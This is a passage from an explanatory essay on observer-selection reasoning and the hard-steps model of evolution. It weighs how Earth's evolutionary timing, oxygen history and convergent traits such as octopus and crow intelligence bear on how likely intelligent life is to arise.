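Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior (the probabilities someone starts with before seeing the evidence), which many people accept is partly a matter of judgement. Neal thinks the comparison fails because a prior, unlike a reference class, expresses beliefs about the world. His objection seems right for the choice between humans and all animals, since two people could agree on every fact about chimpanzees and still disagree about p by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

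Combining SIA with SSA makes the choice of reference class irrelevant, provided the class includes everyone who could have made your observations. Let C be the number of observers in the class under some hypothesis, and D the number with exactly your evidence. SIA multiplies the hypothesis's probability by C, and SSA then multiplies it by D/C, the share of the class with your evidence. The combined factor is C × D/C = D, which doesn't depend on the class.

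Even this combination assumes that you should treat each observer in your situation as equally likely to be you, which philosophers still dispute. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, examine a problem for this assumption involving Boltzmann brains, which form by chance from random fluctuations and contain false memories. If a theory of the universe implies that such brains vastly outnumber ordinary people with the same experiences, the assumption suggests that you are probably one of them. They consider giving ordinary observers more weight instead, which avoids this sceptical conclusion but creates other puzzles, including when to let your beliefs follow known objective chances.

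### Conditioning on everything you know

Neal's own proposal, Full Non-indexical Conditioning, uses neither assumption and needs no reference class. You take everything you remember, including the smallest details, and ask how likely it is under each hypothesis that someone with exactly those memories exists. "Non-indexical" means that you leave out the fact that this person is you.

One of his examples shows why the word "full" matters. You take part in an experiment with an unknown number of subjects, and at first every number from 1 to 20 seems equally likely. Each subject tosses a coin three times in a separate room. You get heads, tails, tails. If you use only the fact that some subject got this sequence, the probability that there are 20 subjects rises from 5 to 6.9 per cent. Any other sequence would have raised it by the same amount, so you would change your estimate whatever you tossed,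 even though the tosses are unrelated to the number of subjects.

The fact that you in particular were recruited should change your mind, because it was twenty times as likely with 20 subjects as with one. It raises the probability of 20 subjects to 9.5 per cent. Neal argues that you can get the right answer without mentioning yourself if you use all your memories instead of just three coin tosses.

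We can apply his method to p. Suppose the chance that any given civilisation contains someone with exactly your memories is e, which must be extremely small. With N planets, there are about N × p civilisations, so the chance that such a person exists is about e × N × p, as long as this is much less than 1. When we compare two values of p, e and N cancel, and the odds change by the ratio of the two values, just as they do under SIA.

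The method gives a different result in a universe large enough to contain many exact copies of you, because someone with your memories would almost certainly exist whether p was high or low. The odds would therefore stay the same, as they do under SSA with evolved observers. For this reason, Neal restricts most of his argument to universes too small to contain such copies, and he warns against trusting thought experiments pushed to extremes. In Koonin's infinite universe, every person has infinitely many copies.

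Neal also separates two versions of the Presumptuous Philosopher. In one, the theories disagree about the size of the universe, and he thinks we can draw no clear conclusion. In the other, the theories agree on the size but disagree about how densely intelligent species are spread, and he thinks it is correct to favour the theory with more observers. The question about p is of the second kind, because it is about what share of planets succeed.

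His argument tests the rules by adding imaginary companions, who are extra observers, to each puzzle. To illustrate the general idea, we can imagine that every planet with life has a watcher who would have been there whether or not intelligence evolved. Our watcher sees humans appear and correctly takes this as evidence that p is high, because she could have seen no intelligence evolve. It would be strange if we and she still disagreed about p after sharing all our evidence. A defender of SSA could reply that we and she started from different positions, because she might have watched a failure and we couldn't have.

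### Which rule to use

No rule avoids every unwelcome result. The watcher gives us good reason to treat our existence as some evidence that intelligence evolves easily, without depending on SIA's more extravagant claims about infinite universes. But this supports only the direction of the update. It would be reckless to rely on a factor of 10^1000 from a method that becomes unreliable in the very large universes where Hard Intelligence is possible in the first place.

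In practice, we can divide our confidence between the rules. Suppose we start with even odds between Hard and Non-hard Intelligence, trust SIA at 90 per cent and trust SSA, with evolved observers as the reference class, at 10 per cent. SIA makes Hard Intelligence almost impossible, but SSA leaves it at one half, so the weighted average is about 5 per cent. Someone who fully accepts SIA would object to this averaging. For everyone else, even a little trust in SSA keeps Hard Intelligence possible, and learning more requires evidence that our existence did not guarantee, such as how late we appeared and which of our abilities also evolved in other animals.

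## What the timing of evolution on Earth can and cannot show

Because we exist, intelligence must have evolved on Earth before the planet became uninhabitable, but humans could have appeared in the first tenth of Earth's habitable period or in the last. We can use the date humans appeared to limit how many very unlikely changes evolution needed, probably to a dozen or so at most, but not to find out how unlikely each change was.

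### Carter's coincidence

The argument comes from the 1983 paper in which Carter gave his mousetrap example. He compared three lengths of time:

- the time intelligent life took to appear on Earth, about 4 billion years by his figure;
- the time the Sun can keep Earth habitable, which he took to be its full 10 billion years of steady burning;
- the average time intelligent life would take to evolve if planets stayed habitable forever, which nobody knows.

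The time evolution took to produce humans and the Sun's lifetime agree to within a factor of about two. Carter found this odd, because the Sun's lifetime depends on gravity and nuclear burning, while the pace of evolution depends on the complexity of living things.

Carter then considered three possibilities for the unknown average time that intelligence takes to evolve. If it were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, intelligence would usually evolve early, and we should find ourselves orbiting a young star. If it were about the same as the Sun's lifetime, the timing of our arrival would make sense, but two unrelated timescales would have to match by luck. If it were much longer, most planets would never produce intelligence. On the few that did, it would have to evolve before the star died, but there would be no particular reason for it to evolve long before then. Observers on those planets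 would typically see what we see, so Carter chose this possibility. Like SSA, his argument treats us as typical of the observers who actually exist.

Carter's argument also needs a broad prior. If the average time could plausibly lie anywhere in a range of 24 powers of ten, each equally likely, the chance that it falls within a factor of ten of the Sun's lifetime is about 8 per cent. If the range were only six powers of ten, the chance would be a third, and Carter could not have set the middle case aside so easily.

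*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) defends the broad prior by counting unrelated timescales in physics. Of about 3,000 radioactive half-lives, only 38 lie between 0.1 and 10 years, so a half-life picked at random has a 1.3 per cent chance of being within a factor of ten of one year. The average chance over three such examples is 2.6 per cent. But half-lives span dozens of orders of magnitude, and we don't know that evolutionary waiting times vary as much.

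Carter dismissed the first possibility because he could think of no reason why intelligence would be delayed for billions of years on a planet where it evolves easily, but geologists have since suggested one.

### Why hard steps come out evenly spaced

Carter's model divides evolution into steps. A hard step is a necessary evolutionary change whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet's habitable period. Easier steps are almost certain to happen, so he leaves them out.

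Suppose there are n hard steps, with average waiting times t1 to tn, and the planet stays habitable for a time T. In any short interval dt, the chance that the first step happens is about dt/t1. This chance stays nearly constant, because the step will probably not have happened yet. The chance that all n steps happen at n particular moments is therefore proportional to 1/(t1 × t2 × … × tn), whichever moments we choose. Adding up every possible set of moments gives T^n, but the steps have to happen in the right order, and only one order in n! is right. So

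chance of finishing by time T ≈ T^n / (n! × t1 × t2 × … × tn).

If all the hard steps come after the origin of life, this chance is p. If the origin of life is one of the hard steps, the formula gives the chance for a habitable planet, which is smaller than p.

The same reasoning shows when the steps happen on a planet that succeeds. Every set of moments is equally likely, as if someone had thrown n darts at random at a timeline. The darts cut the line into n + 1 pieces, including the time left over at the end, and each piece has an average length of T/(n + 1). The waiting times t1 to tn don't affect these averages.

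The economist Robin Hanson illustrates this with an example about locks that dates back to *The Great Filter* (Hanson 1998). You have one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials, with ten numbers on each dial, so opening them should take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours respectively. You open all five within the hour in only about one attempt in 10,000. The table shows the average times in the successful attempts.

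| Lock | Usual average (hours) | Average when all five open within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| Two dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Three dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| Four dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| Five dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

The five-dial lock is ten times as hard as the four-dial lock, but burglars who succeed spend the same time on both. Someone who heard only from those burglars could learn that the job included about three hard locks, but not how many dials each lock had.

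Hard steps are evenly spaced only on average. With n steps, the standard deviation of each gap is √(n/(n + 2)) times its mean, or about 85 per cent of the mean for five steps, so a single history of life could easily have one gap several times as long as another.

Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953, according to *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). A human cancer typically needs six or seven mutations, each very unlikely in any one cell during a lifetime. But a person has about 3 × 10^13 cells, and about 40 per cent of people develop cancer. Doctors can estimate how rare the mutations are because they can also count the people who don't develop cancer, but nobody has a comparable sample of planets.

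### How many hard steps there could have been

The more hard steps there are, the more likely it is that a successful planet completes them near the end of its habitable period. The chance that it completes n hard steps within the first fraction f of the period is f^n. If humans appeared after 80 per cent of Earth's habitable period and there were seven hard steps, the chance of our being this early or earlier was 0.8^7, or 21 per cent, which is too high to rule out seven steps. With 14 steps, the chance falls to 4 per cent.

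The answer depends on how long Earth will stay habitable, and estimates of that have changed a great deal since 1983.

| Share of the habitable period already used | Number of steps that best fits our date | Chance of being this early with 7 steps | Most steps with at least a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.8% | 4 |
| 70% | 2 to 3 | 8% | 8 |
| 80% | 4 | 21% | 13 |
| 83% | 5 | 28% | 16 |

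Carter first used a figure of about half, so he allowed only one or two hard steps. His candidates were the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the development of the brain. This surprised him because the fossil record had led him to expect dozens. One explanation he considered was that he had overestimated how long Earth would remain habitable.

That now looks right. The Sun grows brighter as it ages, and climate models suggest that complex life has only about another billion years. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, therefore raised his estimate to between four and eight, and proposed these six steps:

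1. the origin of life;
2. photosynthetic bacteria, about 3.5 billion years ago;
3. eukaryotes, whose cells have a nucleus, between 1.8 and 2.5 billion years ago;
4. sexual reproduction, about 1.2 billion years ago;
5. large animals, about 600 million years ago;
6. human civilisation.

Life seems to have started very early, and Carter thought it might have started on Mars and travelled here. In that case, all six steps could be hard. If everything happened on Earth, he preferred a count of five hard steps.

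Hanson and Martin's paper shows that the dates only loosely constrain the number of hard steps. If the habitable period is 5.4 billion years and all the gaps have the same average length, the 1.1 billion years still to come imply 3.9 hard steps. The 400 million years that life took to appear imply 12.5, or anywhere from 5.7 to 26 given the uncertainty in that date. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle value and treat 3 to 12 as plausible. Each estimate is based on one gap, which is a single draw from a very wide distribution, so we should expect estimates this far apart.

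Steps that aren't hard also affect the count. If a process always takes a billion years, as the slow build-up of a gas in the atmosphere might, it leaves less time for the hard steps. Other requirements give a planet only one chance, such as having the right amount of water when it forms. These "try-once" steps don't affect the timing, however unlikely they are.

### Why the number of steps does not limit how hard they were

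Suppose a planet stays habitable for 5 billion years and intelligence needs three hard steps, each with an average waiting time of 50 billion years. The formula gives a chance of success of about one in 6,000. If the waiting times are 5,000 billion years instead, the chance is one in 6 billion. If they are 5 million billion years, it is one in 6 × 10^18. In all three cases, on the planets where intelligence evolves, the steps occur after an average of 1.25, 2.5 and 3.75 billion years, so the inhabitants would find the same kind of fossil record.

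A small number of steps doesn't imply that p is large. Carter points out that a single step with an average waiting time ten billion times the Sun's lifetime would be enough to make us the only civilisation in our galaxy.

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate the difficulty anyway. They fixed the number of steps and used Bayes' rule to estimate the waiting times from the dates of the origin of life, eukaryotes, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. To correct for observer selection, they divided the probability of each set of dates by the probability of finishing all the steps before Earth became uninhabitable.

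They first assumed that each average waiting time could be anything from 10^-14 to 10^10 billion years, with every power of ten equally likely. The lower limit is roughly the time a fast bacterium takes to divide. The table gives the probability they assigned to various chances of intelligence evolving on a habitable planet like Earth, before and after they accounted for the dates.

| Steps in the model | Chance above 1 in 100 | Chance above 1 in 10^12 | Chance above 1 in 10^24 |
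|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42%, then 2.6% | 66%, then 25% | 94%, then 68% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27%, then 0.2% | 51%, then 6% | 84%, then 30% |
| Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | 18%, then 0.03% | 39%, then 1.4% | 71%, then 11% |

If eukaryotes usually evolved within 10 million years of becoming possible, they would be very unlikely to have taken 2 billion years on Earth, so the dates make very short waiting times improbable. But the dates fit a wait of a trillion years and a wait of a billion trillion years equally well. The low percentages in the last two columns therefore depend heavily on the upper limit for waiting times, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit is arbitrary. A higher limit would make intelligence look even rarer. In the four-step model, they would have had to cap each average waiting time at about 4 billion years to get a 50 per cent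 probability that the chance of intelligence evolving is above one in ten.

They consider such a low cap unreasonable because some steps might require many unlikely things to happen at once. They give the example of a protein of 300 units, which would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to find its folded shape by trying possibilities at random. That is a blind search, like the one Baum ruled out for the genome. It might accurately describe the origin of life, before natural selection could help. To apply it to later steps, we would first need to know that partial progress was useless.

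They also repeated the calculation under the self-indication assumption (SIA), which removed the very long waiting times. Both calculations used the same fossil dates, so the estimated waiting times depended more on the choice of assumption than on the dates.

### Life's early start

Life appeared within the first few hundred million years in which it could have survived. Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, argues that observer selection would produce an early start whether or not life starts easily. If several hard steps had to follow before observers could appear, life had to start early to leave time for them. Many people, however, take the early start as a sign that life starts easily.

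The astronomer David Kipping has calculated how much evidence remains after allowing for this. In *An objective Bayesian analysis of life's early start and our late arrival* (2020), he used microfossils to find odds of at least 3 to 1 that life usually starts quickly compared with Earth's lifespan. The odds rose to 9 to 1 if he accepted disputed chemical traces of life from 4.1 billion years ago. He also found odds of 3 to 2 that intelligence is rare, which is close to no evidence. In 2025 he repeated the calculation with a new estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things lived 4.2 billion years ago, which raised the odds of a quick start to about 13 to 1.

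Kipping's model has only one uncertain step after the origin of life, and adding more would weaken his result. If Earth's habitable period is 5.4 billion years and there are two hard steps, the first happens in the opening 200 million years on about 7 per cent of successful planets. With six hard steps, that rises to about 20 per cent. Someone who believes in many hard steps should therefore infer less from life's early start.

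Even if we were certain that life starts quickly, that would mean more planets have life, but it would not raise p, because p concerns only planets that already have life.

*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises a separate objection from Whitmire, who argues that we should assess the fact that life exists on Earth as if we didn't yet know it. Life here would then be much more probable if life starts easily, so its existence would count in favour of that view. This has much the same effect as SIA and doesn't affect the argument from timing.

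### Long-lived stars and expanding civilisations

The T^n rule has an awkward consequence for red dwarfs, which are smaller than the Sun and can last a trillion years. If a red dwarf's planets stayed habitable for 200 times as long as Earth, and intelligence took two hard steps to evolve, each planet would be 200^2, or 40,000, times as likely as Earth to produce it. With six hard steps, the factor would be 6 × 10^13. Almost all observers should then live around red dwarfs, in the distant future.

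Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that something must make red dwarfs at least 10,000 times less suitable for intelligent life than the Sun. The cause could be strong flares, or that planets always keep the same side facing the star. Climate models may eventually show whether either has a large enough effect.

Hanson and colleagues offer a different explanation. They calculate that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear later than we did, unless there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. They suggest that some civilisations expand at a large fraction of the speed of light and prevent new ones from evolving in the regions they control. If so, civilisations like ours have to appear before the universe fills up, however long their stars last.

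They estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's history, and the expansion speed from the fact that we see no expanding civilisations. They set the birth rate by assuming that our date is typical for a civilisation that might begin to expand. On these assumptions, expanding civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

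These are large conclusions to draw from one planet's fossils and the absence of visible alien civilizations. Hanson and colleagues note that most earlier calculations found the date of our appearance unremarkable or only somewhat early, and that nearly all of those calculations left out the T^n rule. If evolution required no hard steps, our early appearance would be much less puzzling.

### Whether there were any hard steps

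Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were no hard steps. They argue that intelligence took so long because Earth itself had to change first, and that each major step followed fairly readily once conditions allowed it. They offer this as a testable alternative to Carter's model and don't claim to have refuted him.

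Their main example is oxygen. Earth's air had almost none for about the first half of its history. It then held low levels for well over a billion years, and reached roughly today's level only 420 to 400 million years ago. The later steps had different requirements:

| Step | Oxygen needed, compared with today's level | When Earth's air met the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Eukaryotic cells | 0.001 to 0.4% | By about 2.2 billion years ago, perhaps earlier |
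| Animals | Perhaps 0.1 to 1% | Disputed |
| Humans | 53 to 59% | Reliably since about 400 million years ago |
| Open fires | At least 88% | About the same time as for humans |

The estimate of how much oxygen humans need is based on the air at the highest permanent settlements. By this measure, people could have lived on Earth for only the last 9 per cent of its history. The requirement for animals is the least certain. In one experiment, yeast that grows in clumps formed much larger clumps with no oxygen or with 72 per cent of today's level than with 27 per cent. A little oxygen might therefore have been worse than none for early multicellular life. But this may not apply to the ancestors of animals, which probably had beating hairs that could move water past them. Yeast has no such hairs.

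Oxygen can't explain the timing of the two earliest steps, the origin of life and photosynthesis that releases oxygen, because both happened without it. Mills and colleagues suggest that life had to wait for oceans to form and large meteorite impacts to stop. Photosynthetic bacteria may have needed the sea to cool below about 70°C, though many climate modellers think it was never that hot.

#### Why a single origin may mislead

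Researchers usually call a step hard because it seems to have happened only once. The candidates that appear most often in the literature are the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, eukaryotic cells, animals and humans. Mills and colleagues give three reasons why something that evolves easily might still appear to have a single origin.

Other origins may have left no trace. Most plants and algae descend from a cell that captured a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long believed this had happened only once. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* captured a different photosynthetic bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, while land plants alone have more than 500,000. If it had lived a billion years earlier and died out, we would probably not know about it. By one estimate, life itself could have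 started at least ten times with only one line surviving.

The first group to make an evolutionary step may also prevent others from making it. Once photosynthetic bacteria were common, a new lineage just beginning to use sunlight would have had to compete with bacteria that already used it well. Humans might be a recent example, if our ancestors drove Neanderthals and other close relatives to extinction. The first group may instead change the environment so much that the step can't happen again. Life probably began when the air had no oxygen, and photosynthesis later added it.

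These are good reasons not to infer that a step was difficult just because it happened only once, but they don't show that any of the five steps was easy. A step would leave similar evidence whether it happened once because it was very unlikely or because the winners shut out their rivals.

#### Hanson's reply

Hanson responded in a blog post, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, and added to it in February 2025, after the paper's final version appeared in *Science Advances*. He accepts that any one major step might have waited for the environment to change. But he objects that the steps are roughly evenly spaced, and that the usual gap between them is close to the time Earth has left. Hard steps predict this pattern, and he thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence without them.

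The even spacing is weaker evidence than he suggests. Mills and colleagues calculate that the gaps between the five candidates average 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 billion. In the hard-steps model, the standard deviation should usually be nearly as large as the average. If five hard steps fell at random in 5.6 billion years, all four gaps between them would be at least 0.5 billion years long about 11 per cent of the time. The candidates are, if anything, more evenly spaced than the model predicts, perhaps partly because people who list great events tend to count two that happened close together as one.

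Hanson's point about the time remaining is harder to answer. If oxygen took 4 billion years to build up, and the Sun allows complex life for 5 to 6 billion, two times are again similar with no obvious connection. Mills and colleagues reply that oxygen might build up faster on some planets and slower on others, or never. But if it usually takes far longer than a planet's habitable period, and Earth was a rare exception, then intelligence is rare for a geological reason. They accept that a version of the hard-steps model would survive in that case.

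Much therefore depends on whether the rise of oxygen was bound to happen. Mills and colleagues think it probably was, once the right kind of photosynthesis existed. Estimates of how long the first big rise took to follow range from about 100,000 years to hundreds of millions of years. In 2007 Carter had already favoured a different account, in which oxygen rose because of biological steps that were themselves hard. In his account, sexual reproduction produced more varied organisms, more carbon was buried in their remains, and the oxygen that would have combined with that carbon stayed in the air.

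Even if Mills and colleagues are right about oxygen, hard steps could have come afterwards. Suppose humans became possible 400 million years ago and will remain so for another billion years. We then appeared 29 per cent of the way through the available time. The chance of appearing that early is 29 per cent with one hard step, 8 per cent with two and 2 per cent with three. So one hard step, or perhaps two, could easily have occurred in those 400 million years, and a single one could make p arbitrarily small. Their proposal removes much of the reason to believe in hard steps, but it doesn't set a lower limit on p.

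Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tested a similar idea. They assumed that there was too little oxygen for land vertebrates to evolve until 800 million years ago, and that intelligence couldn't evolve until land vertebrates appeared 340 million years ago. These assumptions made short waiting times much more plausible, but more than 60 per cent of the probability still went to chances below one in 10^12. Much of that 60 per cent is due to their very wide prior.

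#### Later work and possible tests

The disagreement has continued. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes both models and concentrates on the genetic code and symbolic language, which are close to the two hard steps Carter first suggested. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), which models how civilisations might spread, uses only three parameters because one doubtful assumption can discredit a complicated model. It mentions a 2021 model that relies on an assumption about evolution which Mills and colleagues have criticised.

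Sandora (2019), in *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability*, uses physics to argue against the hard-steps model. If there are many universes with different physical constants, we should expect to live in one of the kinds that contain most of the observers. Sandora calculates that if a planet's chance of life rose in proportion to its star's lifetime, the probability of finding gravity as weak as ours would be only 0.7 per cent. He rejects the hard-steps model on similar grounds, but several models in which oxygen causes the delay also fail his test. The argument assumes that the other universes exist.

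Telescopes may provide better evidence. If life itself rarely starts, few Earth-like planets will have gases in their air that only living things could maintain. If life is common but oxygen-releasing photosynthesis is a hard step, astronomers should find many planets with air like the early Earth's and almost none with plentiful oxygen. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen should be common on the older planets. None of these observations would test the last step, from animals to a technological civilisation. To test that step, they suggest looking for signs of technology, which they expect to be common on old Earth-like planets if there are no hard steps.

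## What traits that evolved more than once can show

Every step that human evolution required must have happened at least once among our ancestors, or we wouldn't be here. But our existence did not require any of those steps to happen again in animals we don't descend from. Biologists call it convergent evolution when the same trait evolves independently in separate lineages. If complex learning also evolved in octopuses and crows, observer selection can't explain those cases.

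### Why a second origin is informative

Bats' sonar is the simplest case because our ancestors never had it. The earlier example started with even odds between sonar evolving on every planet like ours and sonar evolving on only 1 per cent of them. Finding sonar on Earth made the first possibility 100 times as likely as the second.

For a trait that our ancestors had, only origins after the first are evidence of how likely the trait was to evolve. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 other lineages started from the same point as ours, each with the same small chance of evolving the trait.

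| Chance for each lineage | Chance of at least one repeat | Chance of at least three repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.015% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | about 2 in 10 billion |

A huge universe doesn't change these figures. It can guarantee that observers evolve on some planet, but it doesn't make the other lineages on that planet more likely to evolve the same traits. Repeats are therefore useful evidence about p even under SSA with evolved observers as the reference class, where our existence alone provides none.

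The table also counters an argument by the biologist Ernst Mayr. He pointed out that among more than 28 major groups of animals, high intelligence evolved only in the chordates, which include the vertebrates, and, more doubtfully, in the octopuses and their relatives. This is good evidence that most lineages never evolve high intelligence. But a trait that only one lineage in 100 evolves can still be almost certain to appear somewhere on a planet with 1,000 lineages.

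The calculation assumes that the lineages are independent, but all animals on Earth share a planet and a long early history. A trait that evolved twice is therefore evidence only about what happened after the two lineages split. Tool use in chimpanzees adds little evidence because they and humans may have inherited the ability from a fairly recent common ancestor.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

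The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe it as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Nematodes and earthworms also descend from it. Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles do. They have good memories, communicate by sight and use tools.

Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a vertical tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves to hunt insects. They also pass on their ways of using tools and deceive other crows to protect stored food from theft.

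Humans and elephants share a common ancestor that lived only about 100 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that compares elephants' abilities to those of the non-human great apes. Elephants use tools, have some sense of number, seem to show empathy and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

The octopus is the most informative of the three because its lineage split from ours so early. Elephants and humans both started with a mammal's brain, so elephants can show only that evolution readily improves that kind of brain.

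### What the lineages had in common

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the abilities of octopuses, crows and elephants as unbiased evidence. The changes that happened after each lineage split from ours are unbiased, but observer selection could still have favoured anything those lineages and ours inherited from common ancestors.

Image-forming eyes, for example, evolved perhaps 40 times, by a count that Mills and colleagues cite, and Mayr concluded that their evolution is not at all improbable. Yet all these eyes detect light with proteins called opsins, and some of the same genes, such as PAX6, help control how they develop. The common ancestor of the animals with these eyes already had both opsins and those genes. If opsins were extremely hard to evolve, eyes could have evolved 40 times on Earth and still be absent from almost every other planet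 with life. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that intelligence might similarly have depended on some obscure feature of the ancestor we share with octopuses.

The astronomer Charles Lineweaver thinks this objection is decisive. In *Paleontological Tests* (2007), he estimates that the lineages that evolved eyes were separate for only about 500 million of their 4,000 million years and shared the same ancestors for the rest. Dolphins and humans separated about 85 million years ago, from an ancestor that already had a head, a small brain and 500 million years' worth of genes for modifying it. Lineweaver argues that such animals had limited ways to adapt, so some of them were bound to end up with larger brains. Alien life would not have inherited the same options.

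However, the share of time two lineages spent apart is a poor measure of their independence, which depends on whether the difficult changes came before or after they split. Their 3 billion years of shared ancestry as single cells may have determined very little about brains. But Lineweaver is right that repeated evolution on Earth can't show how often other planets produce an equally promising ancestor.

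If the common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates already had a central nervous system, the two groups had less left to evolve separately. *Revisiting nerve nets* (Jokura and Jékely, 2026) reviews a long dispute over whether early two-sided animals had one or only a loose net of nerve cells. In the marine worm *Platynereis*, three genes mark out bands along the nerve cord in nearly the same arrangement as in vertebrates, which suggests that both inherited a central cord. Other biologists think nerve nets condensed into cords many times, with the help of shared genes. Several groups of simple worms seem to have gained or lost nerve cords independently.

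The lineages also evolved on the same planet, so any luck in the Solar System's layout, Earth's geology or even the laws of physics would have helped octopuses as much as humans.

Finally, similar behaviour doesn't guarantee similar brains. Shulman and Bostrom compare octopuses and crows to chess programs, which can beat any human at chess but can't easily be adapted to other tasks. An octopus brain might work well at its present level, yet no series of small improvements might lead from it to a brain like ours. In that case, we could infer little from how easily it evolved about how hard it was for our own intelligence to evolve.

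### Whether neurons evolved twice

Shulman and Bostrom wrote that nervous systems evolved only once, and so might have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. Evidence from comb jellies, soft-bodied sea animals also called ctenophores, has since cast doubt on the single origin. Genetic studies suggest that comb jellies may have been the first group to branch off from all other animals.

Comb jellies have neurons, but sponges and the tiny, flat placozoans don't. If comb jellies branched off first, there are two main explanations. Either the ancestor of all animals had neurons, which sponges and placozoans later lost or changed beyond recognition, or comb jellies evolved neurons separately from other animals. Leonid Moroz and colleagues argued for separate origins in 2014, when they published a comb jelly genome.

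Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues (2023), in *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore*, found another difference when they used electron microscopy to reconstruct part of the nervous system of a young *Mnemiopsis leidyi*, a common comb jelly. In most animals, neurons are separate cells that communicate through junctions called synapses. The five nerve-net neurons in the reconstruction shared one continuous outer membrane and had no synapses between them, though they did form synapses with other kinds of cell. Burkhardt and colleagues concluded that comb jelly nerve nets may resemble those of other animals only superficially, but they left the number of origins open.

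Burkhardt told Science News that comb jellies might have a mixture of two nervous systems with different evolutionary origins. In the same article, Joseph Ryan of the University of Florida doubted that the fused net was evidence of a separate origin.

Ryan has since helped to produce evidence for a shared origin. *Molecular and electrophysiological properties underlying calcium signaling in muscle cells of ctenophores* (Bobkov, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) describes muscle cells from the same species, chosen partly because they are easier to isolate than its neurons. The cells have the same basic kinds of electrical channel that other animals use to fire nerve and muscle cells, and their physiology and gene activity are also similar. Bobkov and colleagues conclude that the nerve and muscle cells of comb jellies, jellyfish and two-sided animals all descend from an electrically excitable cell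 in the ancestor of all animals. Comb jellies might still have evolved their own nervous system from that cell.

Whether comb jelly neurons evolved separately is still disputed. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* treats the neurons of jellyfish and two-sided animals as almost certainly related, but considers their relationship to comb jelly neurons unclear. *Neural connectome of the ctenophore statocyst* describes a second kind of fused nerve net, around the comb jelly's balance organ. Jokura and Jékely call comb jelly nets a "convergent solution" to coordinating a body, but they too mention a separate origin only as a possibility.

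If neurons evolved separately in comb jellies and in other animals, it is much less likely that they required extraordinary luck. That wouldn't show that most nervous systems can develop into large brains, which comb jellies never evolved. Shulman and Bostrom describe a possible trap in which simple nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but very few have a design that can be extended to human-level intelligence. Whichever design comes first fills the available niches and keeps better ones from getting started. Most planets would then never reach human-level intelligence, while the few that did would have fossil records much like ours. Octopuses can't be used to test for this trap, because they would have inherited the same successful design as we did.

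### Why only one species builds telescopes

As far as anyone knows, human-level intelligence has evolved only once on Earth. Some scientists still expect it to be common. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argues that it is both predictable and probable, according to *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021). The astronomer Carl Sagan thought there might be many routes to it, each unlikely, but with a substantial chance that at least one would produce it.

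Lineweaver calls this expectation the Planet of the Apes Hypothesis, after the film in which other apes take over once human civilisation collapses. He objects to charts that show brain size rising steadily through the fossil record. Elephants, he says, could chart nose length and find the same upward trend leading to themselves. A chart of any species' most extreme feature, traced back through its ancestors, can show a trend like this.

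He also argues that large brains needn't lead to technology, since dolphins have had them for about 20 million years without building a radio telescope. He asks what occupied the niche for human-like intelligence a billion years ago, if there is such a niche, and why no species on an isolated continent evolved to fill it.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest another possible reason humans have no rivals: the first human-level species may prevent others from evolving. Humans have driven many species to extinction and firmly occupy the niche of dominant tool-user. Apart from the surviving great apes, all other hominids are extinct, although researchers still debate whether humans caused the Neanderthals' disappearance. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* distinguishes how strongly a niche favours a trait from how many organisms the niche can support. A niche could strongly favour human-level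 intelligence and still have room for only one species that has it.

Even without any blocking, we shouldn't expect to find a rival. Suppose animals like crows and elephants give rise to a species with human-level intelligence once every 20 million years on average. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, so the chance of another appearing in that time is about 1.5 per cent. If one had evolved 5 million years ago, it would probably have spread across the world, and its members would be the ones asking this question. This weakens Lineweaver's point about isolated continents, because a much earlier civilisation on any of them would probably have prevented ours.

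His point about dolphins is stronger because it concerns how quickly clever animals develop further. If large-brained animals took an average of 2 million years to produce a human-level species, the chance of going 20 million years without one would be about 1 in 22,000. The chance would be 37 per cent if the average wait were 20 million years, and close to 100 per cent if it were 20 billion. The delay is therefore evidence against a very easy last step, but it doesn't distinguish a moderately easy step from an extremely hard one.

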